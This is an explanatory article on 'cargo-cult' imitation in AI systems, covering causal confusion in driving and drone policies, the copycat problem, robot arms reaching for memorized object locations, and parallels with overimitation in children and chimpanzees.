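# Cargo-cult imitation of human work by AI systems

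## What it means to copy an incidental feature

Cargo-cult imitation means copying parts of an example that accompanied success without causing it. Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a script that refreshes a program's settings file, and the script first backs up the old file. In many human-written scripts, that step protects work that would otherwise be lost. Here the program rebuilds the file from scratch on every run, so the backup protects nothing. The script works, the extra line does no visible harm, and a reader might well take it for a sign of care.

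The backup is an incidental feature, meaning a part of a human example that accompanied success without causing it, or that was there for a reason that does not apply in the new situation. Cargo-cult imitation means copying such features as if they caused the result. Researchers have described this behaviour in AI systems that drive cars, move robot arms, write code, draw up plans and carry out research, all of which learned at least partly from records of people at work. Experiments are needed to find out how often it occurs and whether copying explains it, because people can rarely tell either from the finished work.

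### Useless steps, transplanted steps and conventions

A copied step is an incidental feature if the new script doesn't need it. Some of these steps were useless in the original too. Programmers leave behind unneeded imports and checks on values that cannot vary, and a system that learns from their files can reproduce these along with the rest. Other steps were useful in the original but aren't in the new script. The backup is an example, because deleting it from a script that handled irreplaceable data would have put somebody at risk of a loss.

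Conventions such as header comments, a standard order of sections and familiar variable names do not affect what a program computes, but they save time for the next person who reads the file. Judging a file only by how the program runs will therefore misclassify many useful conventions as cargo-cult imitation.

Precautions are the hardest to judge. A check against a rare fault may have no visible effect on a thousand successful runs and then prevent a failure on the next, so a successful run without the check is weak evidence that it is unnecessary. The check's value depends on whether the fault can occur at all in the new setting, and judging that requires knowledge of the setting, such as the fact that the program rebuilds its own file.

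### The paired test

A paired test compares two situations that differ only in whether the reason for a feature holds. In one version of the request, the settings file contains preferences that a user typed by hand. In the other, the program regenerates the file on every run. Everything else stays the same. The tester submits each version many times, counts how often the backup appears, and computes the system's responsiveness to the reason:

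R = 1 − (rate of the feature when its reason is absent) / (rate of the feature when its reason is present)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that backups appear in 60% of the scripts for the hand-typed file and 30% of the scripts for the regenerated one. Then R = 1 − 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, meaning that backups are half as common when there is no reason for them. R would be 1 if the system never backed up the regenerated file, and 0 if it backed up both files equally often. R is negative if the feature is more common where it has no use, and undefined if the feature never appears where it is needed.

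Both rates should appear beside the ratio, because rates of 90% and 45% give the same R as rates of 2% and 1% but leave useless code in nearly half of the scripts that do not need the step. The system must also be able to see the difference between the two situations. If the request never mentions that the program regenerates the file, a backup is a reasonable guess, and a low R then reflects missing information. A high R does not establish understanding either, since the training examples may have lacked the step in settings where it is not needed. Researchers have built a benchmark for generated code on this comparison.

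The underlying logic is much older than language models. Feynman (1974), in *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement address at the California Institute of Technology, praised a 1937 experiment by Young, who wanted rats to go to the third door from wherever he released them. The rats kept returning to the door where the food had last been. Young repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor, and the rats still found that door. They stopped finding it only when he set the corridor in sand, which changed the sound of the floor. By removing one possible cue after another, he found that the rats had relied on this sound, which an observer would not have guessed.

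### How models learn from people

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe large language models as "imitation engines". The imitation starts with text prediction. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model so that the token a person wrote receives a higher probability. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty does not depend on why the person wrote the token, so a line of code that the program needs is scored in the same way as one that the programmer pasted in from habit.

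In a hypothetical collection of scripts, half the files are irreplaceable and half are regenerated, and programmers back up 90% of the former and 10% of the latter. A model that learns the distinction predicts 90% and 10%, which gives an R of 0.89, while a model that misses it does best by predicting 50% for both, which gives an R of 0. Training favours the model that draws the distinction, but only slightly. The average penalty on this one choice falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, which is a small gain compared with everything else the model has to predict in a script. The gain is also available only where the text gives some sign of which kind of file is involved.

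If the programmers instead back up 80% of both kinds of file, a perfect predictor will too. Its R is 0, although it has made no mistake by the standard of its training. Training for prediction alone therefore rewards copying whatever is predictable, and a model that only predicts will tend to be about as responsive to reasons as the people whose work it learned from, or less so where their reasons left no trace in the text. R also depends on how the system chooses its output. If programmers back up 80% of irreplaceable files and 60% of regenerated ones, their R is 0.25, but a system that always picks the most likely continuation would back up every file and have an R of 0.

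It therefore matters how often reasons leave a trace. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote address to software engineers, Shaw (2026) argues that designers seldom record the judgements behind their decisions, so training data contains only a faint "digital shadow" of this knowledge. She cites several papers from a 2026 conference on software architecture in which researchers used AI to recover a system's design from its code. They largely recovered the modules and their dependencies, but not the abstractions that had led to them. Shaw acknowledges that some of the missing context can be inferred from a project's notes and discussions. Recorded reasons are probably scarcest for small decisions like the backup, which hardly anyone explains.

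Imitation learning applies the same idea to action. Engineers record sensor readings and an expert's actions at each moment, then train a system to predict the actions from the readings. The simplest form is called behaviour cloning, which Yiu and colleagues liken to a novice who copies someone's use of a tool without really understanding how the tool works. The recordings also include things that coincided with the expert's decisions but didn't cause them, and researchers call it causal confusion when an imitator relies on these.

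In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. For language models, the score often comes from people who judge the outputs, and they may prefer a script that looks careful to a bare one. Outcome feedback, which comes from a test, a simulator, a proof checker or the world, tends to eliminate features that cause failures. A harmless backup causes none, so outcome feedback will leave it in place unless the score also penalizes time, length or clutter.

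Users can also put worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues their pattern without being trained on them. If every example script opens with a backup, the model's script probably will too, because a handful of scripts gives little evidence of whether the backup was essential or just happened to be in the examples chosen.

### Copying in children and chimpanzees

People also copy useless steps, and psychologists have studied this with experiments that resemble the paired test. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, presented a puzzle box to 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and to 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. A demonstrator removed a bolt on top of the box and pushed a stick into the hole beneath, where it hit a barrier. She then opened a door at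 the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. Only the actions at the front mattered, but the subjects could see this only when the box was clear, because an opaque box hid the barrier.

Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box made a median of 59% of their stick insertions into the useless top hole. When the same animals received the clear box, the figure fell to 6%. Children who took the boxes in the same order put 71% of their insertions into the top hole of the opaque box and 80% into that of the clear one, which was not a significant change. If the opaque box is treated as the case where the step might have had a reason, the formula for R gives about 0.89 for the chimpanzees and −0.13 for the children. The contrast is large, but these values are only illustrative because they rest on six chimpanzees and eight children. Chimpanzees that received the clear box first mostly kept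 ignoring the top hole when they were given the opaque one. Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so they may have learned where to poke without copying how, though this would not explain the drop.

The children's behaviour is harder to explain, because children of that age can usually tell which actions matter. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the habit and tried to suppress it. They first praised children aged three to five for spotting needless actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. An experimenter then opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, adding a needless step, and left the room. The children performed that step far more often than children of the same age who had not watched an adult. In another experiment, the experimenter told children beforehand to ignore anything "silly and extra",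 and they copied just as much.

Copying fell to the background level only when the object came in two disconnected halves, with the needless step performed on one half and the useful step on the other. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically assume that an adult's deliberate actions on a new object are causally necessary, unless that would require one thing to act on another without contact. When the experimenter used an awkward handle to turn part of one object, 78% of the children who copied the needless turn found an easier way to make it, copying the change in the object but not the clumsy movement that produced it.

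Later work has complicated this account. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* notes that a transparent object can still be mechanically puzzling, so some apparent over-imitation may be ordinary learning about how the object works. In that study, children who copied a useless action rated it as sillier than non-copiers did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they believed it was necessary. A wish to please the demonstrator does not explain every case either. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate, posing as a visitor, open it in view of the public. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied every needless step, unaware that they were in an experiment. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*,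 other studies have found over-imitation across cultures but no evidence of it in other primates.

In *‘Over-imitation’*, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies and judged the behaviour flexible and normally functional. Copying everything is sensible when a mechanism is hidden, because leaving out a step may prevent the result and an extra step usually does little harm. Hoehl and colleagues therefore do not count copying on the opaque box as over-imitation. Copying can also serve a social purpose, such as building a bond with the person demonstrating.

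Part of this defence also applies to AI systems. Much of what they learn from is opaque in the relevant sense, and conventions matter to the people who read their output. But Yiu and colleagues point to a difference. Children trying to learn a skill use the other person's goal to discard apparent mistakes and failed attempts, and in 2023 it was an open question whether large models did the same. In the experiments, children who could identify needless steps copied them anyway, so a useless step in human or AI work is weak evidence that whoever or whatever produced it lacked the relevant causal knowledge.

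### The origin of the term, and the objection to it

The metaphor comes from the address in which Feynman praised the rat experiment. He described South Sea islanders who had watched aircraft deliver goods during the war. To bring the aircraft back, they later built runways, lit fires beside them and sat a man in a hut with wooden headphones. He said the form was perfect, but no aircraft landed. He applied the image to research that follows the outward forms of science without its honesty about possible error. Programmers adopted it for code that people copy without knowing what it does.

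Anthropologists object that the story misdescribes the movements. Lindstrom's *Cargo cults* (2018) traces the phrase to a November 1945 issue of a colonial news magazine, in which a resident of the territories used it as a slur. Scholars then applied it to many different Melanesian movements, some of which long predated the war. Typically, a prophet brought messages from ancestral spirits and persuaded a community that social harmony and new or revived ritual would bring "cargo", which could mean manufactured goods, moral salvation or freedom from colonial rule. Several movements became churches or political organisations, and the leader of one won a seat in Papua New Guinea's parliament before independence. Most anthropologists have dropped the term as misleading, though a few defend it.

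The objection applies to the analogy itself. In Lindstrom's account, the rituals appealed to spirits, so they were not simply failed attempts at airfield engineering. Hoehl and colleagues add that members of these movements copied selectively, choosing colonial practices whose purpose was unclear to them. *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025), an essay for programmers, argues that the popular version owes much to a sensational 1962 film, leaves out decades of colonial oppression and has become a lazy insult with contradictory meanings. In *Even More Strange Stories of Desire*, Lindstrom similarly calls the phrase a "literary cudgel" in the hands of bloggers.

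The term is still widely used. Shaw uses it for the mistake of treating incidental activity as the cause of a result, and Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, applies it to chatbots that produce words of affection that no one feels. Both repeat the wartime story. The following sections use "cargo-cult" only as an established label for copying incidental features, without implying anything about the people of Melanesia.

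## Driving programs that treat the brake light as a reason to brake

A driving program can predict a human driver's actions almost perfectly and still be unable to drive. The best-known explanation is in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which opens with two hypothetical programs that use the same neural network and learn from the same recordings by behaviour cloning. Model A receives the whole camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only Model B drives well, because Model A has learned to brake when the light is on.

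Suppose a 1,000-frame recording contains five braking episodes of 20 frames each, and the brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" makes two errors per episode because it starts and stops braking one frame late. That makes 10 errors in 1,000 frames, or 99% accuracy. A rule based on the road that misjudges 20 frames is 98% accurate, so training favours the rule based on the light.

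Suppose a program driving a car brakes exactly when the brake light is on. The light starts off, so the program does not brake and the light stays off, even if a pedestrian steps into the road. If something else pressed the brake once, the program would hold it down indefinitely, because braking keeps the light on.

If the tester controls the brake light, a paired test with and without a pedestrian would reveal that the program brakes in response to the light. With the light held on, the program brakes as readily on an empty road as it does for a pedestrian, so its responsiveness to the reason for braking, R, is 0. With the light held off, it never brakes, so R is undefined. The driver's recordings contain few such comparisons because the light and the hazard nearly always appear together.

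### Why more information can make a policy worse

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. De Haan and colleagues write Xᵗ for the observations at time t and Aᵗ for the expert's action. Some observed factors, such as a pedestrian's position, cause the expert's action, while others, such as the state of the brake light, are nuisance variables. In the causal diagram, an arrow runs to Aᵗ from each cause but not from the brake light.

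Arrows also run from the previous moment, Zᵗ = [Xᵗ⁻¹, Aᵗ⁻¹], to all the present observations. Earlier braking switches on the light. The earlier scene also affects the present one, since a pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there, which gives the driver a reason to keep braking. The past is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes the light and the present braking correlated even though the light doesn't influence the driver.

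This correlation also holds in the recordings engineers set aside for testing, so a good score on them doesn't reveal the problem. It breaks down when the policy takes over, because the policy's own actions then determine what it observes next. To handle this change, a policy has to model p(A | do(X)), the expert's response if somebody set the observations by hand. Cloning instead models p(A | X), the expert's response when those observations happened to occur. The two differ for the brake light, because switching it on by hand would not make a driver brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must have the right set of causes.

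Model A could have ignored the dashboard, but nothing in its training encouraged it to. The extra information did harm because the model could use it to predict the recordings more easily.

Statistics alone may not reveal which inputs cause an expert's actions. In MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action. A planted nuisance variable carried 0.654 bits, more than the first cause. After conditioning on the previous moment, all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the past almost completely determines the present state. A common causal-discovery algorithm would then classify all three as having no influence on the expert.

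### The experiments

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. The experts were programs that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action, replacing it with random noise in the two non-visual tasks, MountainCar and Hopper.

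All the policies predicted unseen expert actions with almost no error. Policies that didn't receive the previous action as an input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did needed many more demonstrations to match them, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse.

The experimenters had set a trap in these tasks. For evidence from a more natural setting, they turned to *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's own navigation system as the expert. The policies received the camera image and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and some of the plans also showed the car's own recent positions.

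| Overhead plan | Held-out prediction error ("perplexity") | Average distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the direction of travel, with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Facing the direction of travel, without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| North at the top, with history | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |
| North at the top, without history | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |

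With either plan, history improved prediction but made the driving worse. The collision rates varied widely between runs (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55 in the first pair), but the pattern is the same on every measure. De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence of causal confusion. They are weaker evidence than the planted tests, because no experiment established what information in the history the policies used. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the failure to overfitting to the expert's data.

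### Choosing among possible causes

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that starts by treating every input as a possible cause. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. Each can be written as a string G of ones and zeros, with a one for each input that influences the expert. If the inputs are pedestrian, speed and brake light, the string 110 represents the hypothesis that the pedestrian and the speed influence the expert and the brake light does not.

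Training a separate network for each graph would soon become impossible, so a single network learns the policies for all of them. At each training step, the program draws a random string G that represents a graph, zeroes the inputs that G marks with a 0, and trains the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs and G. An engineer can then get the policy for any graph by giving the network that graph's string.

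The program cannot determine from the recordings which policy is right, so in the second stage it collects new evidence. If an expert is available, the program lets a mixture of the policies act, finds the situations where they disagree most, and asks what the expert would do there. Otherwise, it samples a graph, runs the corresponding policy for an episode, and records the total reward. It then fits a regression to the results, which gives each input a weight, and favours inputs that seem to help when it samples the next graphs. After enough episodes, it keeps the most probable graph. The regression needs only one weight per input, even with 30 inputs, which allow about a billion graphs.

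In MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version performed nearly as well as the untampered policies within tens of episodes, and it identified the true causes. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the planted number. Querying the expert worked in the two simpler tasks but not in the Atari games. The usual alternative is DAgger, in which the imitator acts, an expert labels the resulting situations, and training resumes with those labels added. DAgger needed hundreds of labels to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

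The method assumes that each input represents one thing. Camera images do not meet this assumption, so another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 separate factors, which reduced performance somewhat. Results also got worse when the researchers deliberately mixed the MountainCar inputs together. They had validated the method only in simple synthetic settings, and it requires letting doubtful policies act, which is acceptable in Pong but dangerous on a road.

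In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs neither rewards nor extra questions to the expert. They randomize the starting state of each demonstration and check which observations depend on it. The brake light does not depend on the starting state, because no braking has happened yet, so the method can hide the light from the imitator. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method never hides a true cause, though they tested it only on two small control tasks.

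### Copycats and stopped cars

These experiments always added the previous action to the input, but real systems can often infer it from their observations. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car waiting at a red light that turns green. The driver brakes for many frames and then accelerates for many frames. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only at the frame where the driver switches, but on the road it would never start moving. They call this the copycat problem and expect it wherever an expert's successive actions are similar and the observations reveal the previous action, as two consecutive camera frames can.

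They looked for it in six simulated robots, giving each policy the joint positions from the last two time steps. They then measured how well another network could predict a robot's next action from its previous nine actions. The imitator was more predictable than the expert in all six tasks. In Hopper, the squared prediction error for the imitator was about one-eighth of the expert's. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some copies of a running robot never started to move.

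History was still useful because a single set of joint positions does not show how fast anything is moving. In five of the six tasks, the policies with two time steps earned more than those with one. The shortcut reduced this benefit, but removing the history would have eliminated it. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and penalized the policy when this succeeded. The second network also received the current action, so the penalty applied only to information about the past that the current action did not need. The walking robot's reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert and 2,170 for DAgger with 1,000 expert labels. The improvement in image-based tasks was not yet significant.

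A car's speed can have the same effect as its previous action. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained policies in a driving simulator on a camera image, a navigation command and the current speed. In the recordings, a car that is standing still nearly always stays still in the next frame. The policies learned to associate low speed with no acceleration, so they stopped too often and had difficulty starting again, which is known as the inertia problem. Unlike the brake light, speed is something a good driver needs to know, and without it the policy could not learn when to accelerate or brake.

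Codevilla and colleagues compared training sets of 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours and found that the share of runs that failed because the car sat still rose with the amount of data. Most of the added hours repeated ordinary driving, so they contained little that would correct the habit. Training the network to predict the car's speed as well made it use more information from the image. Success in an unfamiliar town and weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

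### A mistaken cause or an unfamiliar situation?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute these failures to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. Covariate shift means that the situations a policy meets differ from those it trained on. Feedback makes the shift worse, because one wrong action leads to an unfamiliar situation and so to further errors. They argue that a confounder matters in causal inference when it is hidden, and in these experiments the imitator could observe everything relevant. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network flexible enough to represent the expert, cloning would recover the expert's policy.

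If a policy errs at a rate ε in the situations the expert encounters and acts for T steps, the number of mistakes can grow as fast as T²ε, a known bound. If the policy can learn to recover, the number grows only as Tε. For 50 steps and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 25 mistakes and Tε is half a mistake.

The brake-light recording fits this account well. The light and the road give different cues in only 10 of its 1,000 frames, and only five of those show a hazard with the light off. When the program drives, every frame of an emergency is like those five. Ten thousand times as much data would contain 50,000 such frames, and a flexible network could reduce its error by learning from them to watch the road. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find which situations the learner gets into, then giving the matching expert frames more weight. This needs no further answers from the expert,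 but it fails if the expert never entered such situations.

They also question the experimental evidence. With 25 demonstrations, their plain cloning scored −107.8 in the standard MountainCar task, where the expert scored −99.6, and 3,258 in Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and report reasonable results with stronger optimization and different kinds of model. This suggests that some of the original failures came from the training set-up.

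The two sides agree on more than their wording suggests. De Haan and colleagues also describe causal confusion as an effect of distributional shift, since relying on the brake light does no harm until the situations change. Their account identifies the input that will fail, which tells an engineer what to test. The rival account explains why the failure grows and which data would help. The substantive disagreement is over whether enough data would cure the problem, which depends on whether the imitator can observe all the causes of the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues concede that if it cannot, the causal reading is right and even unlimited data will not be enough.

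Later theory has concentrated on that case. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish facts that only the expert knows from disturbances that nobody observes at the time. They show that if a disturbance affects both the recorded actions and the states that follow, cloning remains biased no matter how much data it is trained on. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) applies the same scheme to the brake light, treating the road hazard as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light. In the original example, though, the hazard is visible through the windscreen, so this interpretation applies only where the camera misses it.

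### Where the problem stands in 2026

Recent systems still fail in this way. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy to fly a drone through simulated forests, using about 5.5 million frames from an expert program. The policy's median error on unseen expert frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of 60 missions. When Lee replaced one of its inputs, the last velocity command, with the command from another frame, the output changed by a median of 0.85 metres per second. Replacing the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. The earlier driving results lacked such direct evidence of copying.

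Removing the last command did not help, because the policy then relied on the drone's measured velocity. A first round of DAgger raised success to 21.1%, but a second lowered it to 12.8%, and none of four further training recipes exceeded 15.6%. DAgger is the standard remedy for covariate shift, so the lack of further improvement is evidence against the view that the training data only lacks the right situations. That evidence is not conclusive, because the expert had information that the policy lacked and Lee trained each version only once.

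Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call such failures a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and group them with those of robot arms misled by the layout of a scene. They argue that no amount of data removes the shortcut in their own setting, where a large, fixed model proposes a robot's movement, a human operator sometimes overrides it, and a small network learns the difference between the two. If the model proposes 5 centimetres and the operator moves 7, the network should output +2. But if the network receives the proposal as an input, it can cancel the 5 exactly and then learn the operator's whole movement of 7 from the camera images.

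Their theorem shows that, for any training set, learning the correction is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. A clone with enough data might work well, but the small network gets no benefit from the large model, and a few corrections are not enough for it to learn the task alone. In a simulated task of placing a pad, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time. The full system succeeded 95.0% of the time without the proposal as an input and 40.0% with it.

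Researchers have not agreed on how robot policies should use history. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that many policies now leave it out. The paper proposes the opposite of the copycat remedy, which is to train the policy to predict its past actions so that it retains information about them. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that, with suitable settings, a policy with a long history could match one with a short history, but that the benefit of predicting past actions was unclear. In *BPP* (2026), training a policy to infer the hidden state of a task from its history cut success from 56% to 19%. The inferences were accurate on demonstrations but failed on the policy's own runs, which the paper attributes to the demonstrations having too few examples of recovery from mistakes.

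Copying does not explain every failure that involves earlier frames. *MOON* (2026) studied navigation programs that keep following a wrong course. Most of the harm remained when the earlier frames were replaced with noise or copies of the current frame, so the programs cannot have been repeating what the earlier frames showed.

For cars, the standard measurements make the problem hard to detect. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that the error usually measured on recorded drives depends mostly on the car's own motion and changes little when researchers remove the input from the cameras and other sensors. Newer driving programs built on vision-language models, which process images and text together, do better when they control a simulated car. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that these gains could come from either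 causal reasoning or new shortcuts in the language.

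## Robot arms that reach for where the object used to be

In recordings of a robot arm at work, each object is usually in about the same place. Reaching for the object and reaching for that place are then the same movement, so an imitator can learn to do either. The place is incidental, because the demonstrator reached there only to get the object.

Many recent studies of this problem use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model that can already locate named objects in a picture, then train it on demonstrations. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten. A typical instruction is to pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time.

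### Grasping at empty air

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores are inflated because LIBERO tests models on the tasks they trained on, with the same instructions, objects and goals, and starting positions that differ too little to notice. The researchers made larger changes and tested OpenVLA, an open model, and π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still went to the bottle's usual spot and closed on empty air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

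Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models were recalling memorized movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor benchmark by much of the same team, describes the same failures but cautions that they do not by themselves establish memorization. The missing bottle is a weak test because the requested task is impossible and the demonstrations don't show what to do instead.

The results with random letters are also hard to interpret. In three of LIBERO's four groups, the layout of the scene usually reveals the task, so a model can succeed without reading the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that three models kept high success rates on LIBERO with the instruction removed. But in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, and π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the Object group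 and from 98.0% to 11.7% in the Goal group, where all ten tasks share one scene.

### Three places the arm could go

A more informative test moves the object but keeps it within reach, so that the task is still possible. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two such tests on six models, using five tasks from the Object group. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a "reach" if it closed on the requested object.

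The first test switched the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the six models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42.

We can treat this as a paired test in which the feature is a reach to the usual place and the reason for it is that the object is there. In unchanged scenes, π0 and π0.5 both closed on the object in all 200 episodes. After the swap, π0 still went to the old place in 197. π0's responsiveness to the reason, R, is therefore about 0.02, compared with 0.40 for π0.5.

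The swap does not show whether the layout or the instruction sends the arm back. In the second test, Zhang and colleagues left a familiar scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it, using an instruction the model had learned in another scene. They chose scenes where three possible rules would send the arm to three different places. An arm that follows the scene goes to the place used in that scene's original task. An arm that retrieves a location from the instruction goes to where the requested object stood in the demonstrations for that instruction, which the researchers call the object's training place. An arm guided by sight goes to the object.

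| Model | Episodes | Place of the scene's original task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly followed the scene. In the three π models, the new instruction redirected the arm, but nearly always to a remembered location. Both habits are shortcuts that work in familiar scenes and fail when the scene or the request changes.

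Jiang and colleagues got a different result for π0.5. When they requested another object in the same scene, the arm went for the scene's original target in 86.5% of simulated trials and for the requested object in 13.0%. On a real arm, the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%. The choice of scenes may partly explain why the simulation results disagree. The demonstrations in the Object group put the requested object in one of only two places, so the location learned for a newly requested object is often where the original target stands. An arm that goes to the location it learned for each instruction would then pick up the original target and appear to be choosing it based on the scene.

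### Blocking the two pathways

Zhang and colleagues examined π0.5's attention to find out whether it had located the moved object. The model represents the image, the instruction and the planned movement as sets of tokens. Each token draws information from others, and attention is the weight it gives to each of them. In π0.5, the words naming a moved object gave 6.4 times the average weight to the parts of the image showing it. Those parts received only 1.3 times the average weight when the instruction named a different object. In the four other models the researchers measured, the words naming the moved object gave it between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average weight.

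This difference existed before the models trained on LIBERO. All three π models started from the same vision-language model, in which attention follows a moved object. π0.5 kept this ability through its earlier robot training, while π0 and π0-FAST lost it.

Attention to an object's location does not by itself show that the location affects the arm. In π0.5, the instruction can influence the movement in two ways. In the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, and movement tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the direct pathway, movement tokens attend to the instruction. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway by setting the relevant attention weights to zero, without changing the image, the instruction or the trained model. If the object's location did not affect the arm, blocking the grounding pathway would not change its reaches.

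They repeated the swap test with a stricter count. In two of the five tasks, the swap had put the requested object where objects from other tasks had been during training, so the arm might have gone there because it had learned to reach there. Excluding reaches in those two tasks lowered the unmodified model's total from 43 to 29.

| Pathway blocked in π0.5 | Closed on the moved object (strict count) | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
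|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Each row covers 200 episodes. Completed tasks can outnumber reaches because they include the two tasks that the strict count leaves out. Without the grounding pathway, the arm never reached the moved object, so the location had been guiding it in the 29 successful reaches. Without the direct pathway, reaches more than doubled and returns to the training place fell by about half. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition showed the same pattern: reaches fell from 35 to 0 without the grounding pathway and rose from 35 to 71 without the direct pathway.

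Another experiment tested what the direct pathway carries. In the orange juice task, the researchers gave the image tokens no instruction and let the movement tokens read an instruction for a second object. In all 50 episodes, the arm went to where that object had been during training, compared with 30 of 50 when the movement tokens read nothing.

In unchanged scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct pathway, and in 213 of 250 with only the grounding pathway blocked. Either pathway can therefore handle most familiar scenes. As in causal confusion, training on the demonstrations does little to favor the rule that still works when the situation changes.

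### Missing and overridden information

An arm that reaches for the object's old location may lack information about where the object is now, or it may have that information but be guided more strongly by something else. Watching the arm doesn't show which is true, but blocking the competing influence does, because the arm will improve only if it already had the information.

π0 appears to lack information about the object's new location. Even with the direct pathway blocked, it still went to the old location in 198 of 200 episodes and never reached the moved object. In π0.5, the information is often present but overridden, though this varies by object. For example, the words "BBQ sauce" drew no particular attention to the BBQ sauce, and neither strengthening the grounding pathway nor suppressing the direct one helped the arm find it.

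Jiang and colleagues found that they could identify the requested object from a model's internal states even when the arm picked up a different one. This does not settle the question, because a model may represent which object the user wants without representing where it is.

Zhang and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a correction that needs no further training. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps, and at each step it predicts a direction of adjustment, v. The method also computes the direction with the object names hidden from the main camera's image tokens, and the direction with the whole instruction hidden from the movement tokens. Subtracting each of these from v gives the effect of the grounding pathway, v_g, and the effect of the direct pathway, v_d. The corrected direction is

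ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

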